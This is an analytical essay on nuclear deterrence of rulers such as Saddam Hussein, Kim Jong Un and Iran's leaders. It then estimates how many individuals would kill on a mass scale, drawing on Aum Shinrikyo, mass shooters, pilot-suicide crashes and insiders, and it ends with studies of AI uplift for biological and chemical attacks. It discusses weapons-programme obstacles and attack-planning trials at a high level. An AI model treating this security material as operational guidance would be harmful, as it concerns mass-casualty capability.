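The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued in *An Unnecessary War* (2003) that Saddam Hussein attacked when he expected to get away with it. When he invaded Iran in 1980, it was isolated, weakened by revolution and trying to overthrow him. Before he invaded Kuwait in 1990, the American ambassador told him that Washington had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, including his with Kuwait, so he had not ignored a clear threat. He had used chemical weapons only on people who could not retaliate with their own. Mearsheimer and Walt concluded that he could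 not use a nuclear weapon, or blackmail anyone with one, without inviting his own destruction.

The 1991 Gulf War provides some evidence that such states could be deterred. Saddam had threatened to use weapons of mass destruction against Israel if the American-led coalition attacked him. Golov (2017) notes in *Deterrence in the Gulf War* that Iraq then fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against coalition troops either. But American investigators later concluded that Iraq used them in March 1991 against Shia rebels, who could not retaliate.

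It is harder to say why Saddam held back. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to him that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons, terrorism, or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 oil wells, so one part of the warning failed. The implied nuclear threat was a bluff, since Bush had privately decided against carrying it out. Saddam may have believed it anyway, or he may never have been desperate enough to use such weapons, because the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad.

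Golov argues that only Iraqi evidence can show whether American and Israeli threats deterred Saddam. American forces captured the regime's files in 2003, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) describes millions of records, including recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers. In a recording from January 1991, he asks for chemical and biological weapons to be ready, but only for use in great necessity. This suggests he was saving them in case his own survival was at stake.

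A few months before the invasion of Iraq, Patrick Morgan (2002) argued in *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East* that Saddam cared only about his power and survival, so deterring him meant leaving him alive and in office if he complied. Morgan thought the Bush administration was giving up its strongest threat by promising to remove him whatever he did. Nobody found out whether Morgan was right, because Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) summarises an Israeli general's verdict that his country's intelligence agencies had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons, partly because they failed to see that Saddam's main goal was survival.

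The best reply to Mearsheimer and Walt was that even a sane Saddam might destroy himself through misjudgment. In *The Threatening Storm* (2002), Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, called him "unintentionally suicidal" because he wanted to live but badly misjudged his enemies and had few advisers willing to correct him. Morgan granted much of this. Saddam had wrongly expected that Iran would be easy to defeat and that nobody would seriously object if he seized Kuwait. In 2003 he misjudged the Americans too, doubting that they would march on Baghdad.

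Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, found from the records that Saddam hoped a nuclear weapon would keep Israel from using its own, which would let him fight a bloody conventional war against it. He could probably have been deterred from firing a nuclear weapon, but having one could still have led him to start a disastrous war. The records therefore undermine the claim that he could not be deterred, but not the claim that letting him have the bomb was dangerous.

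### North Korea

Knopf reports that in the 1990s advocates of missile defence named both Saddam and Kim Jong Il as volatile dictators who might be undeterrable. The American government did not consistently act on that belief. In June 2006, when North Korea was preparing to test a long-range missile, two former Clinton administration officials called for a strike on the launch site. Knopf notes that the Bush administration refused, and that some of its officials told reporters they expected deterrence to work.

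The claim came up again in August 2017, this time about North Korea. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wrote that the United States could tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons as it had tolerated thousands of Soviet ones. H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, disagreed, asking how classical deterrence theory could apply to a regime that brutalised its own people, threatened its neighbours and might now threaten the United States with weapons of mass destruction. He had already called a North Korea able to threaten the United States "intolerable", the word Kennedy had used about China, and said that military options had to include preventive war.

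McMaster's evidence that a ruler starves and imprisons his people does not show that the ruler cannot be deterred. Such a ruler may care little if his people die in a war, so threatening them may not deter him. But Stalin and Mao also killed their own people on an enormous scale, and that does not mean they were indifferent to losing power.

In January 2018 the Korea specialist Victor Cha pointed out a contradiction in the case for a limited strike on North Korea. Its supporters thought Kim Jong Un was too irrational to deter, but they relied on him being deterred from retaliating.

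North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear device in September 2017 and, two months later, a missile that seemed able to reach all of the United States. Kim met Trump in 2018 and 2019 without agreeing to disarm. A 2022 law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons if an attack on its leadership appears imminent, and in 2024 it sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia against Ukraine. It has not used a nuclear weapon or started a war with South Korea or the United States.

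Events since 2017 are evidence against McMaster's view, though North Korea has used violence on a smaller scale. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed North Korea. Later that year its artillery killed four people on a South Korean island. Kim's regime seems to judge fairly well how much it can do without provoking a war, but one misjudgement could be catastrophic. The 2022 law adds to the danger, since Kim might order a launch if he wrongly believes that an attack on him has begun.

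### Iran and the "martyr state"

Some commentators argued that Iran's rulers would welcome destruction. The historian Bernard Lewis wrote in August 2006 that mutual assured destruction would be "an inducement" to leaders who expected an apocalypse and a reward in heaven. He suggested that Iran might be planning something for 22 August, a date with religious significance, but the day passed without incident.

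Supporters of the "martyr state" thesis had some evidence. RealClearReligion's *Thousands of Paper Cuts, Then a Nuclear Bomb* (2024) points to the war with Iraq, when Iran sent "human waves" of volunteers, often children, to their deaths. Michael Oren, Israel's ambassador in Washington, reported that some Israeli experts thought Iran's leaders might sacrifice half their people to eradicate Israel. The Center for American Progress records a dispute in which Congressman Ron Paul asked why the United States could live with Soviet and Chinese bombs but not an Iranian one, and his colleague Allen West answered that deterrence was "out the window with Iran".

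Grotto (2009), in *Is Iran a Martyr State?*, rejected the thesis. According to The American Conservative's *Iran Still Isn't a Martyr-State*, he found that the evidence for it was far from adequate and that no government had ever knowingly brought about its own destruction. The human-wave attacks show that commanders would sacrifice other people's lives. But when the war threatened the Islamic Republic itself, its founder, Ayatollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire in 1988, comparing the decision to drinking poison. The American Conservative's *Myth of the "Martyr State"* adds that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei controlled foreign policy, not President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, whose remarks caused much of the alarm.

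*Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth*, in The American Conservative, includes the historian Victor Davis Hanson's subtler argument that a leader who convinces others he wants the apocalypse can escape some of the usual rules of deterrence, whether or not he means it. The argument is a reason to be careful with such a leader, but it assumes he is using his reputation to get something, which means he has something to lose.

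Iran's recent conduct looks calculating. In January 2020 an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at a base in Iraq after giving warning. It attacked Israel directly twice in 2024. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its commanders and scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though it had highly enriched uranium. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting, but it answered the United States with a single salvo at an American base in Qatar, again after a warning. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

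On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. This time Iran fired on Gulf states as well as on Israel and American bases, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's main oil routes. A ceasefire paused the fighting in April.

The contrast roughly fits Morgan's argument about Saddam. Iran was fairly restrained towards the United States when it could expect to survive by stopping, and much less so when its enemies were trying to end its rule. Another possible explanation is that Iran concluded from 2025 that restraint had not protected it. Iran accepted a ceasefire both times, which would be surprising if it were seeking martyrdom. But the thesis was about a nuclear-armed Iran, and Iran has not had nuclear weapons.

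### Enemies believed to be deterred

Governments have also made the opposite mistake of assuming that an enemy was deterred when it was not. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach deep into Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This assumption, later called "the Concept", made sense if Egypt wanted to win a war. But President Anwar Sadat wanted to take a strip of the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, to force the superpowers to restart negotiations. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked together. Israel ended the war in a strong military position, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers had died. In 1979 it signed a peace treaty under which it returned Sinai to Egypt.

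Israel had considered whether Sadat expected to win, but it also needed to consider how badly off he would be if he did nothing. Suppose a ruler values regaining lost land at 100, defeat at 0 and the present situation at 20. A war with a 30 per cent chance of regaining the land is worth 30 to him, so he attacks even though he will probably lose. If negotiations raised the value of the present situation to 40, he would wait, even if the threat against him were no more severe.

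Morgan describes similar reasoning in Tokyo in 1941. Some Japanese leaders thought they had very little chance against the United States. But American sanctions, which were meant to deter Japan, made holding back look worse, because they were exhausting its oil and these leaders believed that waiting would end its future as a great power.

Sadat could also be deterred. He attacked Israeli-occupied territory but did not try to advance into Israel, which many people already suspected of having nuclear weapons.

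Hamas misled Israel more deliberately. After a short war in May 2021, Israeli leaders believed that Hamas wanted calm and the Qatari money and Israeli work permits that came with it. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. On 1 October 2023 Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said that Hamas was "very, very restrained". Six days later Hamas fighters killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers thought it beyond Hamas's abilities. Records that Israel later captured in Gaza suggest that Hamas had kept quiet on purpose and hoped that Iran and Hezbollah would join in.

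Captured records suggest that Hamas was not impossible to deter, though some Israelis conclude that it was. Its leaders delayed their attack while they looked for allies, which means they were weighing their chances. They may have expected a regional war that Israel could not win, and misjudged it as badly as Saddam misjudged Kuwait. But they must have known that Gaza's people would suffer terribly, and threats against a population do not deter leaders who are prepared to sacrifice it.

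In each of these cases officials relied on the evidence that was easiest to see. Americans relied on Mao's statements in 1963, and Israelis relied on Egypt's military weakness in 1973 and the quiet border with Gaza in 2023. This evidence did not show what the enemy expected to lose by waiting.

### Why the label was attractive

The Bush doctrine relied on the argument that an enemy that cannot be deterred should be attacked early, because waiting only lets it grow stronger. According to Litwak, the fear that Saddam would pass a nuclear weapon to terrorists drove the decision to invade Iraq. Knopf thinks the administration was too sceptical about deterring states like Iraq, and so overestimated the need for preventive force.

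Morgan found it strange that officials making the case against Saddam said American threats would not restrain him, yet expected his threats to restrain the United States, because Washington would not dare to intervene against a nuclear-armed Iraq. The second fear, of losing influence, was much better founded. In 1961 a State Department report had already warned that a nuclear China would weaken Washington's influence in Asia and make it harder for the United States to intervene for its allies there. It is easier to persuade the public to fight a madman who might destroy their cities than to fight for the freedom to intervene abroad.

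The George W. Bush administration also applied the label unevenly. It invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but relied on deterrence against North Korea, which was much closer to having them and could shell Seoul from its side of the border. This suggests that officials called a state undeterrable partly because they thought the risks of attacking it were acceptable.

The people who called these states irrational may have been sincere. Rulers such as Mao and Ahmadinejad did say alarming things. Officials also had more reason to fear missing a threat than exaggerating one, and the Israeli general in the Carnegie summary complained that his country's intelligence services tended to assume the worst.

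### How much the cases can prove

The historian Francis Gavin has made the fullest case that nuclear alarm keeps returning without good cause. He argues in *Blasts from the Past* that China in 1964 was "a far more terrifying" threat than Saddam's Iraq, and that the Bush administration ignored what its predecessors had learned from it. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he calls the fears that followed September 2001 alarmist at best, since one or two crude bombs would do far less damage than the full-scale nuclear war people had feared before. Pelopidas argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* (2011) that since at least the 1960s American experts have shared one picture of how nuclear weapons spread, and that it biases how they read the past.

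One reply is that the predicted disasters did not happen because alarm led governments to prevent them. President Johnson responded to the Chinese test by appointing a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. It recommended using every means short of preventive attack to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and its work led towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, without air strikes on China. Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be?*, also traces the treaty partly to fear of "unpredictable Red China". Gavin concedes that costly policies might have averted a nuclear tragedy, and that this is hard to prove either way. But one can want fewer nuclear states without believing that any particular ruler is undeterrable.

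The other replies concern the size of the stakes. George Rathjens, an American arms control official who criticised Johnson's study in 1964, argued that the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its biggest cities. On that view, even a small chance of wrongly judging that a state can be deterred might justify a great deal of preventive action. Decades without a nuclear attack are also weaker evidence against a small chance of one than they seem. If a state had the same chance of launching one every year, these would be the odds of it having launched none so far.

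| Assumed chance of a nuclear attack per year | Chance of none by China in 62 years | Chance of none by North Korea in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 98% |
| 1% | 54% | 82% |
| 5% | 4% | 36% |

The record makes it hard to believe that Mao and his successors had a 5 per cent chance of attacking each year, but it is compatible with a 1 per cent chance. For North Korea, it does not rule out even 5 per cent. But a preventive war carries its own risk, which in 1963 or 2017 was probably far above 1 per cent.

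No one can know how these states would have acted without the threats. China and North Korea may never have wanted to use a nuclear weapon first, in which case American threats deterred nothing. The sample is also small, and it may be unrepresentative because governments did not attack some of the states they feared most. The cases do show that officials could learn little from a ruler's rhetoric or cruelty. The forecasts that held up best, such as Johnson's, began with what the ruler could lose.

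### Rulers and lone attackers

Even if every ruler in history could have been deterred, that would be little evidence about individuals in general. About 200 people govern countries at any one time. If they were a random sample of humanity, and one person in a million belonged to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the chance that any of the 200 belonged to it would be about one in 5,000, although the world would contain about 8,000 such people.

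The struggle for power probably screens out most people who want to die or to destroy everything, since they are unlikely to spend decades building alliances and eliminating rivals. It may still favour gamblers, as Saddam's career suggests. Rulers also have a great deal to lose, including wealth, family, office and a place in history. Everyone knows where to find them, so the problem of attribution largely disappears.

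Rulers also need other people to carry out their orders. In October 1962 Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba, but the missiles belonged to the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev removed them. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, bridges and railways. He had nothing left to hope for, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials expected to survive the war, and they obstructed the order.

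These restraints weaken when a ruler is dying or about to be overthrown, or when a few loyal officers can launch a weapon quickly. They are absent for someone who can kill on a mass scale without help. Mao could talk about the death of half of humanity and still have a country to protect. Police who find the same words in a lone man's notebook cannot assume he will be restrained as Mao was, because he may have nothing he wants to keep.

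## How many people would kill on a mass scale at any cost to themselves

The case for preventive policing depends on how many people would kill on a mass scale at any cost to themselves. Bostrom guesses more than one person in a million but gives no data, and data would be hard to collect. Few people would admit to such a wish in a survey, and some who did would be joking. Researchers can count only people who have acted, which leaves out those who had the wish but not the opportunity.

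### People who sought unconventional weapons

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, records groups and individuals outside government who have sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly for ideological reasons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) described 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) extended the count to 2024, for a total of 593.

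Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. In the rest, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them first. Binder could confirm that the weapon itself killed someone in only 65 attacks, or 23 per cent. Known deaths over the 35 years total 546, about 16 a year, though some deaths are missing from the public record. Events have become less frequent since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

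Binder attributes 64 per cent of the events to formal groups and 14 per cent to individuals. An earlier START analysis of 458 events up to 2011 also put lone actors at 14 per cent. Fourteen per cent of the 593 events is about 84, or 2.4 a year, over a period when the world population averaged roughly 6.7 billion. If a different person was responsible for each event, and a person has about 60 years in which to carry one out, roughly one person in 47 million does so.

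This is far below Bostrom's figure, but the two measure different things. Many of these people did not want to kill a crowd. Opponents of abortion carried out 22 of the attacks, many of them with foul-smelling chemicals meant to close clinics. At least 43 per cent of all attacks took place amid an insurgency, where the attackers were trying to win a war. On the other hand, the count leaves out everyone who would have tried if it had been easier. Binder found that the attackers generally lacked chemical or biological skills, so the difficulty probably put off many others.

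NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reported that many of the 517 events were thought to be attempts to kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and that none had clearly succeeded. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, warn officials not to exaggerate the threat, but expect such an attack to remain possible and perhaps become more likely.

### Aum Shinrikyo

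The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo probably tried harder than any other private group to kill on that scale. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion.

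Aum Shinrikyo's violence grew in stages. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and the leaders secretly burned the body. They killed the man's best friend when he tried to leave, and then murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the party of Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then turned to weapons of mass destruction. Members bought land in Australia to look for uranium, researched machines that might cause earthquakes, and acquired a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

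For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed the cult's former leaders about why its biological weapons programme failed. Bleek, who worked on the early part of the project, has summarised the results. The cult made tonnes of biological material and released it in and around Tokyo, but apparently made nobody ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident. It had probably never obtained a dangerous organism. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience working with bacteria. Bleek thinks several other obstacles would have defeated the cult if this one had not. Asahara, the cult's leader, came to suspect that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to make groups like his waste their time.

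The cult had more success with nerve gas. It attacked a residential area of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people, and the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 14 and injuring more than 6,000.

The police could have acted sooner. Nippon.com's *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a 2025 book in which Takashi Kakimi, the most senior official overseeing the investigation, described the delays. After the Matsumoto attack, local police focused on an innocent resident. By August Kakimi knew that one of the casualties was a judge hearing a lawsuit that involved Aum, and that someone linked to the cult had bought chemicals suitable for making nerve gas. On 16 November a police laboratory found traces of the gas in soil from near an Aum facility.

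The subway attack came 124 days later. Before then, officials feared that officers could die raiding a gas plant, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. They also wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, who had no jurisdiction because the cult had committed no known crime in the capital. That changed in February 1995, when members kidnapped a Tokyo notary official, who died in captivity. The police planned a raid for 22 March, and Aum released the gas two days earlier, apparently as a diversion. Six members of the Tokyo force were followers, so one of them may have warned the cult. The reviewer concludes that the police should have raided Aum that November. They already had the evidence, so they didn't need to watch the whole population to find the cult.

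Aum is the usual example of an apocalyptic group, but its leaders cared what happened to them and, at least for a while, responded to the risk of arrest. They expected to outlive the apocalypse. The men who released the gas on the subway had drivers waiting for them, and Asahara hid from the police until they found him in May 1995. In 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times, even though the police pursued it laxly. Bleek thinks that escaping punishment for its early crimes emboldened the cult.

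### Killers who expect to die

Mass shooters in the United States are closer to the people Bostrom has in mind. An FBI study of 160 "active shooter" attacks between 2000 and 2013 found that 64 ended with the attacker's suicide. The Violence Project, a research group with funding from the National Institute of Justice, studied 172 people who carried out public shootings that killed at least four victims between 1966 and 2019. It judged that 30 per cent were suicidal beforehand and another 39 per cent became so during the attack.

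Over those 54 years there were about 3.2 such attackers a year in a population that averaged 260 million. At that rate, very roughly one person in 1.4 million would become such an attacker over a 60-year span, or about one in two million counting only the 69 per cent who were suicidal.

Both numbers are close to Bostrom's guess. They are more informative than the START figures, because guns are easy to buy in the United States and someone who wants to kill a few strangers faces few obstacles. But they leave out people whom the police stopped and people who used other weapons, and they would be lower in most other countries. They also measure willingness to kill four people rather than a million. A suicidal attacker is not necessarily undeterrable, since the crisis may pass.

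### People already trusted with lethal power

Airline pilots offer a different test, because each can kill a hundred or more people within minutes. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The captain could not get back in because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Lubitz had a history of severe depression, and doctors had recently declared him unfit to work. He hid this from his employer, and the doctors, bound by confidentiality, did not report it.

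Investigators have blamed or suspected pilots in at least six other airline crashes between 1990 and 2024.

| Flight | Year | Deaths | Evidence that a pilot crashed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Maroc 630 | 1994 | 44 | Official finding, which a pilots' union rejected |
| SilkAir 185 | 1997 | 104 | American investigators thought so, Indonesia's reached no conclusion |
| EgyptAir 990 | 1999 | 217 | American investigators blamed the co-pilot's actions, Egypt blamed a mechanical fault |
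| LAM Mozambique 470 | 2013 | 33 | Official finding |
| Malaysia Airlines 370 | 2014 | 239 | Malaysian investigators could not determine the cause |
| Germanwings 9525 | 2015 | 150 | Official finding |
| China Eastern 5735 | 2022 | 132 | American officials thought so, according to press reports |

That makes three crashes with an official finding and four disputed ones. The world has more than 300,000 airline pilots now and had far fewer in 1990, so suppose the average was 200,000, which gives seven million pilot-years over 35 years. The rate is 0.43 crashes per million pilot-years on the official findings alone, and one per million if all the disputed cases were deliberate. Over a 30-year career, between one pilot in 78,000 and one in 33,000 would deliberately crash a plane. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

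On this estimate, pilots are 13 to 30 times as likely to crash a plane deliberately as Bostrom guesses people are to belong to his residual, even though pilots have passed medical checks and have good careers to lose. One reason is that a suicidal pilot has a means of death at hand every working day. Lubitz seems to have wanted to die and to have been willing to kill 149 other people, which is different from wanting them dead. Most suicidal pilots do not kill others in this way. If pilots killed themselves at half the world average of about nine per 100,000 people a year, there would have been about 315 suicides in those seven million pilot-years, and the crashes would make up only 1 to 2 per cent of them.

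The count may also understate willingness, because it leaves out failed attempts. In 2023 an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of an Alaska Airlines flight tried to shut down its engines, and the crew stopped him. Screening must also have kept some dangerous people out of the profession.

The rate at which pilots misuse their power is most useful for the situation Bostrom describes just after a dangerous discovery, when only a few specialists could exploit it. If 10,000 specialists were as likely as pilots to misuse their power, the chance of an attack would be 0.4 to 1 per cent a year, or 19 to 39 per cent over fifty years. But pilots may be a poor guide, because a laboratory scientist who wanted to die would have no obvious reason to start an epidemic.

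Nuclear workers have so far done much less harm. In *Al-Qaeda and the Bomb* (Sagan, Hegghammer and colleagues, 2014), the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer describes his study with Andreas Dæhli of plots involving insiders at nuclear facilities. They found one confirmed serious attack involving terrorists, the 1982 bombing of a South African plant still under construction, which killed nobody. Hegghammer thinks there were at worst a handful of others among more than 100,000 terrorist incidents. He and Dæhli also searched jihadist and far-right writings and found no detailed guidance on using insiders. They suggest that terrorists expect the authorities to be watching them and consider recruiting an insider too difficult to try.

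At the same event, Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, described about twenty confirmed seizures of stolen material that could be used in a bomb. In every case where the circumstances are known, an insider was the thief or helped. Most of the known thieves stole what they could and looked for a buyer afterward, and none had a clear link to terrorists.

Suppose that in each of 40 years, 100,000 nuclear workers had enough access to kill hundreds of people. At the pilots' rate, we would expect between 1.7 and 4 of them to have done it. The chance of seeing none would be 18 per cent at the lower rate and 2 per cent at the higher one. So nuclear workers may be less dangerous than pilots, but a power station is also much harder to turn into a weapon than an aircraft in flight.

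Laboratory insiders have a worse record. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, infecting at least 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt. The terrorism scholar Jessica Stern said Ivins had a history of serious mental illness and crimes that his security checks had missed. But she thought he wanted to create demand for the vaccine he was working on. If so, he had a career to protect, and the threat of punishment could have mattered to him.

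| People counted | Rough share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals worldwide in START's record | 1 in 47 million over 60 years | Sought or used unconventional weapons |
| American public mass shooters | 1 in 1.4 million over 60 years | Carried out shootings that killed four or more |
| Airline pilots | 1 in 78,000 to 1 in 33,000 over a career | Crashed a full aircraft |
| Bostrom's guess | More than 1 in a million | Would destroy a city if it were easy |

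The estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, mostly because the opportunities to kill differ. They suggest that Bostrom's guess is reasonable for the number of people who would kill strangers and accept death or prison for it, but they don't show how many of those people would kill a million.

### Would they want millions dead?

Most killers have a particular enemy. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins said that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Mueller (2003), in *Blip or Step Function?*, quotes the remark but accepts that many modern terrorists do want to kill indiscriminately. Still, he counted fewer than 20 terrorist attacks in the twentieth century that killed at least 100 people.

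Aaron Clauset and colleagues found in 2007 that terrorist attacks ten times as deadly are roughly 24 times as rare. This is only partly reassuring, because the pattern reflects both what attackers want and what they can do, so it doesn't show how many killed only ten people because they didn't want to kill more. Aum gives some reason to worry, since its members went from strangling one man to trying to poison a city, and Bleek sees little sign that moral inhibitions slowed them down.

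The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to identify the people who would destroy humanity if they could, by asking who would press a "doomsday button" if one were in reach. Torres describes four types:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must end before a better one can begin. Aum's leaders are an example.
- Ecoterrorists of the most radical kind think that the rest of nature would be better off without people.
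- Misguided moral actors conclude from an ethical theory that extinction would be good, for instance because it would end all suffering.
- Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons, such as rage or humiliation. Eric Harris, one of the Columbine High School killers, wrote in his journal about wanting to wipe out mankind.

People with different motives for mass killing respond differently to threats. An apocalyptic believer may expect to survive, as Asahara did, and a radical environmentalist may hesitate if an attack would harm other species. Someone who believes that all life is suffering has less reason to hold back.

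A recent attacker held something like that belief. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. In material that the FBI linked to him, he objected to bringing people into existence without their consent and called himself a "pro-mortalist", meaning someone who thinks it is better to die sooner and so avoid suffering. According to federal prosecutors, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They charged Daniel Park, who shared some of his views, with supplying materials for the bomb. Park flew to Europe after the attack and died in a Los Angeles jail that June.

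Bartkus is evidence that some people are ready to die and hostile to human life itself. It is less clear that he wanted to kill anyone else, because the clinic was closed that Saturday and had no patients inside. If the prosecutors were right about Park, Bartkus also had help. Park's departure suggests that he, at least, was afraid of prison.

If mass shooters were as common everywhere as in the United States, and one in 100 of them would kill millions if that were as easy as a mass shooting, there would be about 57 such people in the world, or one in 140 million. If ten million people had the means, the chance that at least one of the 57 was among them would be about 7 per cent. Under Bostrom's guess, an attack would be almost certain. Nobody knows whether one in 100 is the right figure, and the result depends heavily on it.

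### Imitation

A first successful attack might show other people that it can be done. Mueller points out that many shocking events were not repeated. When he wrote, Aum seemed to have given up terrorism, and nobody in the United States had copied Timothy McVeigh's bombing of Oklahoma City. But the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 named the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik as an inspiration, and many school attackers have studied Columbine.

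In a 2015 study of mass killings in the United States, Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated that each mass killing with a gun prompts at least 0.3 more, mostly within about two weeks. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek later analysed similar data and found no clear sign of short-term contagion, so the size of the effect is in dispute. If each attack leads to *m* others on average, one original attack produces 1/(1 − *m*) attacks in total, which is about 1.4 if *m* is 0.3 and ten if *m* is 0.9. Attacks on the scale Bostrom fears would attract far more attention than any shooting, which might raise *m*, though horror or a government crackdown might lower it.

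### Whether skill and motive go together

An attack that takes skill requires someone with both the skill and the wish to kill. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the skill and one in a million has the wish. If the two are unrelated, about eight people in the world would have both. If skill is ten times as rare among people with the wish, the expected number drops to 0.8.

Binder's finding that attackers mostly lacked technical ability suggests that skill and the wish to kill millions rarely go together, perhaps because long training screens out unstable people. But Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 45 per cent of violent Islamists with a known university subject had studied engineering, roughly four times the share they expected. If skill were four times as common among people who wanted to kill millions, there would be 32 people with both instead of eight. A group can also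 combine one person's motive with another's training, as Aum did when it recruited scientists who joined for spiritual reasons and only later agreed to make weapons.

The expected number also depends on how much skill the attack takes. If a new tool let one person in ten do what one in 1,000 could do before, 800 people would have both the means and the wish, even if nobody's wishes had changed.

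## How far AI and biotechnology extend what one person can do

The argument for preventive policing depends on someone developing a tool that would let one person kill on a mass scale, and biotechnology and AI are the most likely sources. Myhrvold already expected one from biotechnology in 2013. AI adds to the worry because a person who can't follow a scientific paper can ask a model to explain it, and then ask what went wrong when the experiment fails.

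Much of what a model could tell an attacker is already public, so researchers try to measure *uplift*, the difference between what people can do with an AI model and what similar people can do with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, reviews the evidence on behalf of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to BISI's summary of the same title, major developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results are consistent with a large danger or hardly any, so trials are needed to measure the uplift.

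### Tests at a computer

The largest gains come from tests that people take at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

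Test questions leave out much of the difficulty of real work, because an expert has already decided what to ask and made sure there is a right answer. A novice in a laboratory may not know what the problem is. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced an earlier set of biology questions with more realistic ones, and models' scores fell by 26 to 46 per cent. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), where models design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, the strongest averaged less than 50 out of 100. But these tests involve research, which takes more originality than repeating published work.

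Trials of attack planning come closer to what governments fear. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only the internet, and others used a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The model clearly improved only the radiological plans and made no material difference to the biological ones. Before wider release, Amazon changed the model until it no longer crossed the framework's threshold.

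Two panels of experts, one scientific and one with experience of terrorism or security, also estimated how likely the plans were to succeed. For the biological plans that people wrote with the model's help, the lower of the two panels' average estimates was 7 per cent for releasing the weapon and 2.6 per cent for causing mass casualties. The experts judged only the written plans, which nobody carried out.

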